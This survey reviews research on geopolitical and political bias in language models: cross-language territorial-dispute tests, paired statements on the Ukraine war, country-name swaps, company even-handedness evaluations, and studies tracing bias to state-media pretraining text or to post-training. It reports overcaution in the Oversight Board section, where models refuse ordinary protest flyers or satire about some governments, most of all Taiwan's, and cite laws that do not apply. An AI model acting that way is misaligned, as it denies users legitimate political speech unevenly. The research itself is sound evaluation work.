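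## Testing answers on territorial and political disputes

People on opposite sides of a territorial dispute give opposite answers, so a model has no single survey figure to match. Researchers instead change a detail that should not affect the answer and check whether the model's answer changes. Some ask the same question in several languages. Others have the model rate mirrored statements, one written for each side, or describe the same event with the countries' names swapped.

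### One question in several languages

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a test with about 720 questions on 251 disputed territories. It covers each dispute in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. For example, the model gets the question of whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco in Spanish, Arabic and English, and must choose one country each time.

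The territories come from a Wikipedia list, which also supplies the reference answers. The list gives a single controlling country for 161 of the territories. The other 90 have no reference answer, so they are used only to measure consistency.

Agreement with the knowledge base is the share of English answers that name the controlling country. Consistency is the share of language pairs in which the answers match. If a model asked about Ceuta answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic, only one of the three language pairs matches, so its consistency on Ceuta is 33%.

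A third score, for bias, measures how much more often a model names the controlling country when the question is in that country's own language. Let C be the percentage of answers in the controlling countries' languages that name the controlling country, and N the same percentage for answers in the rival claimants' languages. The bias score is

(C − N) / N.

For GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2023 study, C was 76.9% and N was 63.2%, so its bias score was 13.7 divided by 63.2, or about 22%. A model whose answers never changed with the language would score 0.

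A model that guessed at random would also score about 0, since it would name the controlling country equally often in every language. A low bias score is therefore a good result only if the model also agrees with the knowledge base much more often than random guessing would. Random guessing gives a consistency of 43.5%, because most questions have only two or three options.

A model can also be consistently one-sided, as Qwen3 Max was on Taiwan. A model that assigned Crimea to Russia in Russian, Ukrainian and English would score 100% for consistency.

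Comparing answers with the knowledge base only partly solves this problem, because the country that controls a territory may not be the one that other states recognise as its owner. Israel controls the Golan Heights, for example, but most countries regard them as Syrian. A test would therefore mark "Israel" as correct if it scored answers by control, but "Syria" if it scored them by international recognition.

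An average over 251 territories can also hide changes on individual ones. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, its bias score fell from 22% to 10%. On Crimea, it had answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, but as a peacekeeper it answered "Ukraine" in both. On the Golan Heights, the same instruction made it less consistent. It had answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as a peacekeeper it switched to "Syria" in Arabic.

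Consistency across languages and agreement with Wikipedia can move in opposite directions. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes a retrieval experiment in which four models read articles from state media before answering the BorderLines questions. Their answers were more consistent across languages when they read articles from all the claimants than when they read only those from the country whose language matched the question. But reading all sides also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia.

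### Mirrored statements about the war in Ukraine

A question about who owns a territory produces one name per language, so it can't detect a small shift in a model's leaning. Chupilkin instead had models rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, arranged in ten pairs of one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement. One pair describes Western sanctions as an unjustified or a justified response to the war. Another attributes Russia's invasion mainly to concern for its security or mainly to ambition to dominate Ukraine.

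In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, producing 67,200 scores. Chupilkin calculated a balance for each language by subtracting the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. For example, if average agreement is 20 out of 100 with the pro-Russian statements and 80 with the pro-Ukrainian ones, the balance is −60. The balance can range from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (most pro-Russian).

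Using pairs removes one source of error. If a model is more likely to agree with any statement in Hindi, for instance, both averages rise by a similar amount and the difference between them hardly changes.

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin Chinese and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

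A balance of 0 may not be the right target, because Chupilkin labels statements only by the side they support, and some may have much better evidence behind them than their counterparts. The paired statements are also not exact opposites. Someone could reject both the statement that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO and its counterpart, that Ukraine was justified in seeking to join. The test is therefore better for showing that answers differ between languages than for judging which language's answers are fairest.

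Chupilkin then averaged the balance across each country's official languages and compared these averages with opinion polls, UN votes and aid. The comparisons are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

- In 35 countries polled by the Pew Research Center in 2024, more Russia-leaning answers went with more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57).
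- Among 183 countries, they went with less support for Ukraine in six UN votes between March 2022 and February 2023 (0.38).
- Among 41 donor countries, they went with less aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy (−0.71).

All three models showed the same three relationships, and dropping any single pair of statements left the order of the countries almost unchanged. The correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin averaged together countries with the same official languages, so the pattern does not depend on counting the same scores several times.

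Models' weakness in some languages may still explain part of the pattern. A model that is weak in a language may rate statements near the middle of the scale, whichever side they support. This would move the balance towards 0 and make it look more Russia-leaning, even with paired statements. Sango has very little text online, and so do the main languages of Laos and the Maldives, two other countries near the Russia-leaning end. None of Chupilkin's checks separates languages by how much text they have. But a lack of text can't explain the results for Russian and Mandarin, because both have far more of it than Swedish.

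Chupilkin suggests that the share of wartime messaging in the models' training text differs between languages. The correlations fit this explanation, but Chupilkin did not trace any narrative to training text. That would require examining the text and testing how changes to it affect the answers. Waight and colleagues did part of this for Chinese state media in their *Nature* study.

### Exchanging the countries' names

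A model that favours the American account of an event may be responding to the argument or to the name "United States". To separate the two, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025) collects 109 historical events, each involving two of four powers: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. It provides a neutral description of each event and a statement of each side's view. For the Greek Civil War, the American statement describes helping a democracy resist communism, and the Soviet statement describes foreign interference in a popular movement.

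The model could choose either view, call both incorrect or misleading, or call both equally correct. In the basic version, the two views had no country labels. The researchers then added the correct labels, and later swapped them so that the American view carried the other country's label. They also tested the basic version with an added instruction to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes.

The table shows some of the results for the 14 events involving the United States and China, each tested three times.

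| Model | Chose American view, no labels | Chose American view, told to be unbiased | Called both incorrect, correct labels | Called both incorrect, exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (United States) | 81% | 83% | 7% | 43% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 67% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 36% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (United States) | 29% | 24% | 26% | 76% |

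The models did not always favor the country where they were made. GigaChat-Max, from the Russian company Sber, chose the American view for 64% of the events involving the United States and the Soviet Union.

Telling the models to be unbiased made little difference, perhaps because the instruction didn't specify which answer would be unbiased. A model that already treats the American account as accurate could follow the instruction and still choose that account. But when the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese view at least 93% of the time.

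When the labels were exchanged, three of the four models often called both views incorrect. This result is harder to interpret, because models that followed only the labels would have kept choosing the view marked as American, while models that followed only the arguments would have kept choosing the same text. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models were confused, but rejecting both views may also have been sensible. The statement about Greece begins by saying that the United States supported the Greek government, so presenting it as the Soviet view is misleading.

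A model may also choose the American view because of how the statements are worded. The American statement on Greece names the Truman Doctrine, the US policy of supporting countries against communism, while the Soviet one refers vaguely to "certain Western powers". A model that tends to choose specific statements would choose the American one without favouring the United States.

Salnikov and colleagues also repeated the test in Russian, French and Chinese and found only marginal differences, which seems to conflict with Chupilkin's results. But with so few events, the test could easily miss a real effect. In one set of results, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view over the Chinese one for 79% of events in English and 57% in Chinese, a difference of only three events out of 14. Models also chose one of four options instead of giving a rating from 0 to 100, so a model could become less sure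 of the American view without changing its choice.

Exchanging names works better when the request contains no historical details that identify the country. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes such a test. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on what people may post, and Meta funds it through a trust. In March 2026, its researchers asked ten models, including one of Meta's, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Only the place and the target changed. All the requests were in English and came from Australia.

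On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They refused 34% of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes explained its refusals by citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not apply in Australia. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

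Taiwan does not fit the pattern. Although people there can criticise their government freely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four places in the freer group. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four. One possible reason is that both models treated anything about Taiwan's government as part of its dispute with China, but the study did not test this.

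Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports on the study, but its title simplifies the findings. It refers to Western leaders, though three of the five places in the freer group are Chile, Japan and Taiwan. It also leaves out the models' opinions, which followed a different pattern. When the researchers asked for a yes or no, the models were more likely to recommend supporting the governments in the freer group, and more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive ones. In 57% of those answers about protests, the model's reasoning mentioned risk, so many of them may have been safety warnings rather than praise for the government.

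DeepSeek-V3.2 was a clearer case of political favour. It gave 60 yes-or-no opinions about China's leaders and institutions, and all 60 were favourable.

### The companies' tests of even-handedness

In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of political bias that compare a model's replies to people with opposing views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. For example, one prompt might be a request for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other a request for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two replies are equally detailed and well supported, and whether the model helped as willingly with both requests. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

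Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 Maverick (66%). The differences among the top four are too small to matter. The comparison with GPT-5 may be unfair, because the Claude models were instructed to be even-handed in a system prompt (standing instructions a company adds before each conversation), and GPT-5 didn't have one.

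OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the role of the border, while the strongly conservative one includes the claim that the country is being invaded. A model judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

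The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was low on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions affected the models most.

Both tests centre on the United States. OpenAI took many of its topics from American party platforms and wrote the questions in US English. The company says early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but gives no figures. Anthropic acknowledges that it focused mainly on current US politics and did not assess the models in international contexts. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans equally and still give different answers about the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkish.

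The method could work for territorial disputes too. Researchers could ask for the best case for Spain's claim to Ceuta and the best case for Morocco's, each in Spanish and Arabic, and compare the four replies. The model would not have to pick a winner. But researchers would be assuming that both claims deserve equally good treatment, which people on one side of a dispute may reject.

### Errors that can look like bias

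Translation can change a question in ways that look like bias in the model. Li and colleagues found that Google Translate was inconsistent in languages with little text, sometimes rewording the question when only the place name had changed. They therefore translated one template per language and inserted the names separately. This keeps the wording constant but can produce faulty grammar in languages where nouns change form. Chupilkin also translated the statements by machine and checked them automatically, so a mistranslated word could have shifted the scores in some of the 112 languages.

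Even a correct translation can introduce a political position through a place name. The usual Spanish name for the Falkland Islands, "Islas Malvinas", is also the name Argentina uses in its claim. If a model favours Argentina in Spanish, the name may have had as much influence as the language. Kim and Kim reduced this problem in their study of East Asian disputes by using both sides' names, such as Dokdo/Takeshima for the islets that South Korea and Japan both claim.

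Refusals also affect the results by leaving gaps in the data. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Opus 4.1 rarely gave a yes-or-no opinion, while Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick almost always did, so the overall figures for opinions mostly describe the models that gave them. Counting refusals as neutral could hide bias, since a model that writes flyers against one government but refuses to write them against another is treating the two differently. Reporting refusals separately for each country is safer.

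Forcing a choice has the opposite effect, because it can produce an answer that favors one side when the model would normally favor neither. Kim and Kim tested this on four disputes: Dokdo/Takeshima, the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, the women forced into sexual slavery by Japan's wartime military, and the heritage of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, which both China and Korea claim. They asked five models about each dispute in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. One version of the question was open ("What do you think about...?"). The others asked the model to judge as a historian, to mark a statement true or false, or to choose between two countries.

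On the three disputes involving Korea, the Korean model Bllossom took Korea's side in 2 of 12 answers when the question was open and in 11 of 12 when it had to choose between two countries. The other ten answers to the open question were neutral or unusable. All five models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and four of them are small, so newer ones may behave differently.

A forced-choice score can also leave out important context. When GPT-4 answered "Russia" to the Russian question about Crimea, it added that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian. BorderLines records only "Russia", so this answer gets the same score as one that treats the annexation as legitimate.

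Free-form answers avoid these problems, but someone has to judge which side each answer favours, and a model used as the judge may itself be biased. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 score some of the replies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise.

High agreement shows that the judges apply the instructions in a similar way, but not that they are fair. Two models trained on much of the same English text may share a slant, which would make their scores agree. A more direct check would be to give the judge two essays on an invented border dispute that are identical except for the countries' names. If it rates one essay higher, the difference must come from the judge.

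## Tracing biased answers to pretraining or post-training

A developer who finds that a model favours one side of a dispute needs to know where the bias came from before trying to remove it. If the model learned it from web pages during pretraining, the developer can look for better pages. If it came from the example answers or ratings used in post-training, better pages may not help, because the same post-training would produce the bias again.

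Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about where bias originates. One links answers that favour governments to state media in the pretraining text, and the other concludes that geopolitical bias begins in post-training.

### State-coordinated text in training corpora

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies, five of them about China. They acknowledge that none is decisive alone, so their argument depends on how well the results fit together.

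They first searched for the Chinese government's wording in CulturaX, the open corpus that Sahu and colleagues also sampled. They compared its documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both "state-coordinated media". A program counted a CulturaX document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

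About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that named certain political leaders or institutions, and close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

Most of the matching documents contained just a few passages of official text, and only 12% came from a known government or news site, so a count based on web addresses would miss most of them. This may be why the WorldStateMedia audit attributed only 0.2% of Chinese pages to state media, although it used a different corpus. A match also doesn't show that a page supports the government, since a critic's page that quotes an official speech at length would match too.

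Companies rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models could complete official phrases from memory. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave the first ten words of each to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models came close to the original ending for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

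Official language was harder to predict than ordinary language. In a sample of Chinese web text, 6% of the official openings had only one ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The models had therefore probably seen the official phrases in training, though this doesn't show that the phrases affected the opinions they expressed.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test for an effect on opinions, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its original training text. They made three versions by continuing its pretraining on different kinds of Chinese text. They trained the first on scripted news and the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained the third on ordinary web pages, excluding pages that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

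The researchers then gave all three versions the same short post-training, on about 6,700 mostly English examples, so that the models could answer questions. For comparison, they gave the same post-training to the original Llama 2, which had not been trained on the extra Chinese text.

The researchers asked every version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged which answers were more favourable to China. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it did not differ from the comparison model. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

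When asked whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The answers to other questions differed less. For example, all the versions described local elections in China as at least somewhat fair and just.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions.

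The versions had identical post-training, so post-training can't explain why they differed. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of state media in an ordinary corpus. The model was trained on the scripted news just before post-training, and models tend to be influenced most by recent training data. In a company's corpus, the same articles would be scattered among billions of others. The 80% figure therefore shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed those of any commercial model.

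### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models had learned from state media in this way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language, without knowing which answer came from the Chinese-language question. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, when it was about other countries.

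In a similar test with a model judge, Claude 3 Opus scored 88.2% and GPT-4o scored 84.0%. Smaller models from the same companies scored lower, with 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

The researchers had written these questions themselves, so they repeated the test with real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Some came from conversations with ChatGPT and others from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

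The last study covers 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Most text in Norwegian or Vietnamese, for example, probably comes from one country. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more likely the answer in its own language was to be the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, or the local-language ones were slightly less favourable.

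This pattern generally disappeared for questions about the United States, so it doesn't just reflect a tendency for some languages to produce more positive answers about everything. It is still a correlation, like those Chupilkin found for the war in Ukraine. People in countries with little press freedom may also write favourably about their leaders for reasons other than state control.

### Newer models and the study's limits

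Most of the commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated some of the tests on newer ones and published the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. A panel of six model judges found that all nine gave answers more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also holds in the repeated test. The memory test is harder to compare over time because only the newer models were told to continue the text directly, as *Memorization Evidence* explains.

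DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of the comparisons, because its English answers were already very favourable to China. For example, they described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". The researchers therefore also compared different companies' models in the same language, using the method in *Cross-Model Audit*. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

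The new results exclude any question that a model refused in either language, and both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused almost a quarter of the questions. If those were the most sensitive ones, the results describe only how the two models handle milder questions.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they identified only part of the text shaped by the state. They also cannot compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that never saw this text. Chinese writers may also favour China without government influence. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model's answers more favourable. But people wrote those pages under censorship, so this comparison can't fully separate the state's influence from the writers' own views.

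A company could remove the language gap by translating every question into English before the model answers. The researchers point out that this would hide a sign of state media's influence without removing the influence.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent reached a different conclusion in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026) by comparing the base and post-trained versions of seven open models. Three of the models came from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, and four came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI.

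Each model read short accounts of invented incidents between two real countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The model chose which country, A or B, acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the order and the roles of the countries, and asked which one acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China as the more justified country and its opponent as the less justified one. The main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models' answers usually switched countries between the two questions.

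The scores are in log-odds. If p is the probability of choosing China over the other country, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 0 means the model is equally likely to choose either country. A score of +1 means it has about a 73% chance of choosing China, and +3 means about 95%. A negative score means it is more likely to choose the other country.

The table gives the scores of the Chinese companies' models in English.

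| Model | Company | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen changed the most, with scores that correspond to a 46% chance of choosing China before post-training and 95% afterwards. The three Western models' scores moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04.

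Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the company's home region. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because seven coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Mistral's model did not favour France, the company's home country, in English (−1.46), though it scored +0.45 in French.

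Six of the seven base models scored between −0.15 and −0.73. The researchers describe these models as near neutral, which is generous, since −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. They treat the seventh, GLM's base model, separately because it behaved so differently. It may have been trained on post-training examples before Zhipu released it.

A base model can also have a preference that this test doesn't detect. In English, Mistral's base model gave A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score means very little. The other base models almost always answered A or B, but a model that is bad at multiple-choice questions might split its probability evenly between the letters, whatever it had learned about the countries. Bladon and Bent say they can't rule out such hidden preferences.

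Qwen's large score also depends on the format. When it had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, it scored +0.84, picking China only slightly more often than the other country. An instruction to answer neutrally reduced its score on the "more justifiably" question from +3.09 to +1.37.

However, Qwen's preference went beyond what it had learned about China. In a test with invented countries, it scored +0.88 for Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and −1.03 for Bretherland, which sounds English.

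All the models are small, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the topics where a Chinese company would have the most reason to control the answers. The study cannot show whether Alibaba intended the change, which could be a side effect of training the model to be helpful or to avoid harmful answers.

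### Default countries at each stage of training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues made a similar comparison of the countries that models mention by default. They put their 1,320 English questions to eight open base models and their post-trained versions. On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 in the base models to 341 in the post-trained ones. Mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343, while those of India fell from 146 to 92.

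They also tested OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes versions from several stages of training. After pretraining, OLMo learns from example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and further post-training produces the final model. The table shows how often three of the models mentioned Japan and the United States at each stage.

| Model | Country | Base model | After example answers | Final model |
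|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo-2 7B | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo-2 32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| OLMo-2 32B | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| OLMo-3 7B | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |

Most of the change came when the models learned from example answers. OLMo-2 7B moved mainly towards favouring the United States, and OLMo-3 7B towards favouring Japan. The choice of examples might explain this difference, but the researchers did not examine them. Sahu and colleagues found little cultural content in some post-training datasets, so a few examples about Japan could have a large influence.

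The comparison has two weaknesses. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a different prompt, with sample questions and answers to imitate. OLMo-3's base model also gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions, including those where it merely repeated a country from the samples.

Neither weakness seems to explain the result. OLMo-3 7B mentioned Japan about 5 times per 100 questions answered before it was trained on example answers, and 32 times afterwards. The preference for Japan and the United States largely remained when the researchers gave the final OLMo models the base models' prompt. The evidence that post-training shapes which countries models mention by default is therefore fairly strong, at least in English.

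### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies of political bias are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because they examined different stages of training. In the Llama experiment, Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text and kept the post-training the same. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training, so the pretraining was the same. Both stages can affect a model's answers, so neither result rules out the other.

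The studies also measure different things. The *Nature* paper's tests of commercial models compare answers across languages, while the claim that bias begins in post-training rests mainly on English scores. When Bladon and Bent repeated their test in Chinese, all seven base models favoured China more than they had in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. The gap between languages therefore existed before post-training, as one would expect if it came from the pretraining text.

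Post-training did not clearly widen this gap. Five of the seven post-trained models favoured China more in Chinese, but Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +1.92, and Baichuan's also fell. On average, the gap was only 0.20 larger than in the base models, which could easily be chance. The base models' gaps were small too, and Claude translated the scenarios, so differences in wording could explain some of them.

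The subjects also differ. Much of the state-coordinated text is about China's leaders and institutions. A model could learn from it to praise the National People's Congress without learning to take China's side in an invented airspace incident.

One way post-training could have produced Qwen's preference is by bringing out something the base model had already learned. For example, the base model might have absorbed a favourable view of China from Chinese web pages but been unable to express it in a multiple-choice test. Something similar may have happened in the Llama experiment, where a model post-trained on mostly English examples praised China's government because of text it was trained on earlier.

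Alternatively, Alibaba's post-training may have added a preference that the base model lacked. The example answers could have presented China favourably, or the raters could have scored such answers higher. Cleaning the pretraining text would then do little to remove that preference.

Post-training can also weaken or redirect what a model learned earlier. When Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese without changing their content, the scripted news had a smaller effect on the model's answers. GLM moved from clearly disfavouring China to being almost neutral.

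Refusals are more likely to come from post-training. Fortune (2026) discusses the *Nature* study alongside the Oversight Board's report on political speech and concludes that the censorship problem goes beyond training data. Declining a request for a protest flyer is assistant behaviour, which models mostly learn after pretraining.

### Tracing an answer to particular documents

Comparing stages shows when a bias appears but not which documents caused it. If the training data is open, researchers can search it for the wording of an answer. For example, they could search the pretraining corpus and the post-training examples for "whole-process people's democracy", then check who wrote the documents that contain it. If the phrase appeared in thousands of web pages but in none of the post-training examples, the model almost certainly learned it in pretraining.

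A search like this can't show that those pages made the model favourable to China, and it will miss documents that make the same argument in other words.

Another method estimates how much each document affects the probability of an answer. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. If the model takes a step of size η to learn document d, the log-probability of answer a changes by approximately

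η ∇log p(a) · ∇log p(d).

Each ∇ term is a list showing how the log-probability would change if each parameter increased slightly. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the total is positive, learning the document makes the answer more likely. An article praising a party congress could therefore get a high score for a favourable answer about Xi Jinping, even if the two share no phrases.

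These scores are estimates, and calculating them for billions of documents takes a lot of computing power. They can also understate the effect of repeated text. If 1,000 websites carry the same article, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy may get a low score even though the copies together have a large effect. Researchers can check the estimates by removing a whole group of documents, retraining the model and asking the same question.

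Only the company behind a closed model can do any of this. Outsiders can use a memory test like the one in the *Nature* study to show that a model has probably seen a phrase, but the test can't show at which stage the model saw it or what effect the phrase had on the model's opinions.

### An experiment that would separate the two stages

Bladon and Bent suggest repeating their test on models like OLMo, whose developers release a version after each post-training step. This would show which step introduces a preference, but not what the pretraining text contributes, because every version was pretrained on the same corpus.

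To measure the effects of both pretraining and post-training, researchers could train two models from scratch, one on a corpus that includes state-coordinated text and the other on a corpus that replaces it with different Chinese writing on the same subjects. They would then make two copies of each model and post-train one on neutral example answers about China and the other on favourable ones.

The table shows what researchers might find under three simple explanations. The numbers are invented percentages of answers that favour China's government, first for the model trained with state-coordinated text and then for the model trained without it.

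| Explanation | Base models | After neutral post-training | After favourable post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pretraining text matters | 80 and 50 | 80 and 50 | 80 and 50 |
| Only post-training matters | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 80 and 80 |
| Post-training brings out what the text taught | 50 and 50 | 80 and 50 | 80 and 50 |

Real results would probably be a mixture. For instance, the text might raise the score by 10 points and favourable post-training by another 20.

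The researchers would need a test that works equally well at every stage of training. They could compare the probabilities a model gives to a favourable and an unfavourable ending of the same sentence instead of asking multiple-choice questions, because this doesn't require a base model to follow instructions. They should test in both Chinese and English, since a preference for one side and a gap between languages may have different causes.

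The main obstacle is the cost of training many models from scratch, which is why Waight and colleagues continued training an existing one instead. Small models would be cheaper to train, but the results might not apply to the large models people use. In the *Nature* study, each company's larger model had the larger gap between Chinese and English.

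## Adding text from under-represented regions

A developer can teach a model more about a region during pretraining by repeating the region's text already in the corpus or by finding new text to add. Repeating text takes far less work, because the developer only has to change how often the training program draws on each language.

### Reweighting languages

Developers commonly raise each language's token count to a power a between 0 and 1. If language i has nᵢ tokens, its share of training is

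nᵢᵃ / Σⱼ nⱼᵃ,

where the sum covers all the languages. At a = 1, each language gets the share it has in the corpus. At a = 0, all languages get equal shares. *UniMax* (2023), a paper on dividing training between languages, expresses the same rule through a "temperature", which is 1 divided by a.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, and each language is sampled in proportion to its token count raised to the power a. At a = 1, Swahili makes up 1/1,001 of the training data, or 0.1%. At a = 0.3, English has a weight of 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9, and Swahili has a weight of 1, so Swahili's share rises to 1/8.9, or about 11%. In a training run of 500 billion tokens, that is 56 billion tokens of Swahili. Since the corpus has only 1 billion, the model would train on each Swahili document about 56 times.

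An a of 0.3 is not unusual. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) used almost the same setting, a temperature of 3.3, in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*.

*UniMax* introduces a method that limits the number of passes through each language's text, to avoid heavy repetition, and splits training among languages as evenly as that limit allows. With a limit of four passes, Swahili would get 4 billion of the 500 billion tokens, or 0.8%. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes a training run with a limit of six. Swedish and Persian, which had plenty of text, got one pass each, Estonian got about 4.5, and most of the smaller languages got six.

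### The limits of repetition

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, measured how much repeating text helps. In more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, they mixed a limited amount of one kind of text, such as 50 million tokens of German, with English text that never ran out. They got similar results with French and Swahili.

Repetition helped at first, but after too many passes the models memorised the German text and became worse at predicting German they had not seen. The best number of passes rose with the length of training, reaching 15 to 20 in the main experiments and about 35 in one with Wikipedia text. Earlier research, in which models repeated all their training text, found that four passes were nearly as good as new text and that repetition stopped helping after about 40. Sedova and colleagues think the constant supply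 of new English text delays memorisation.

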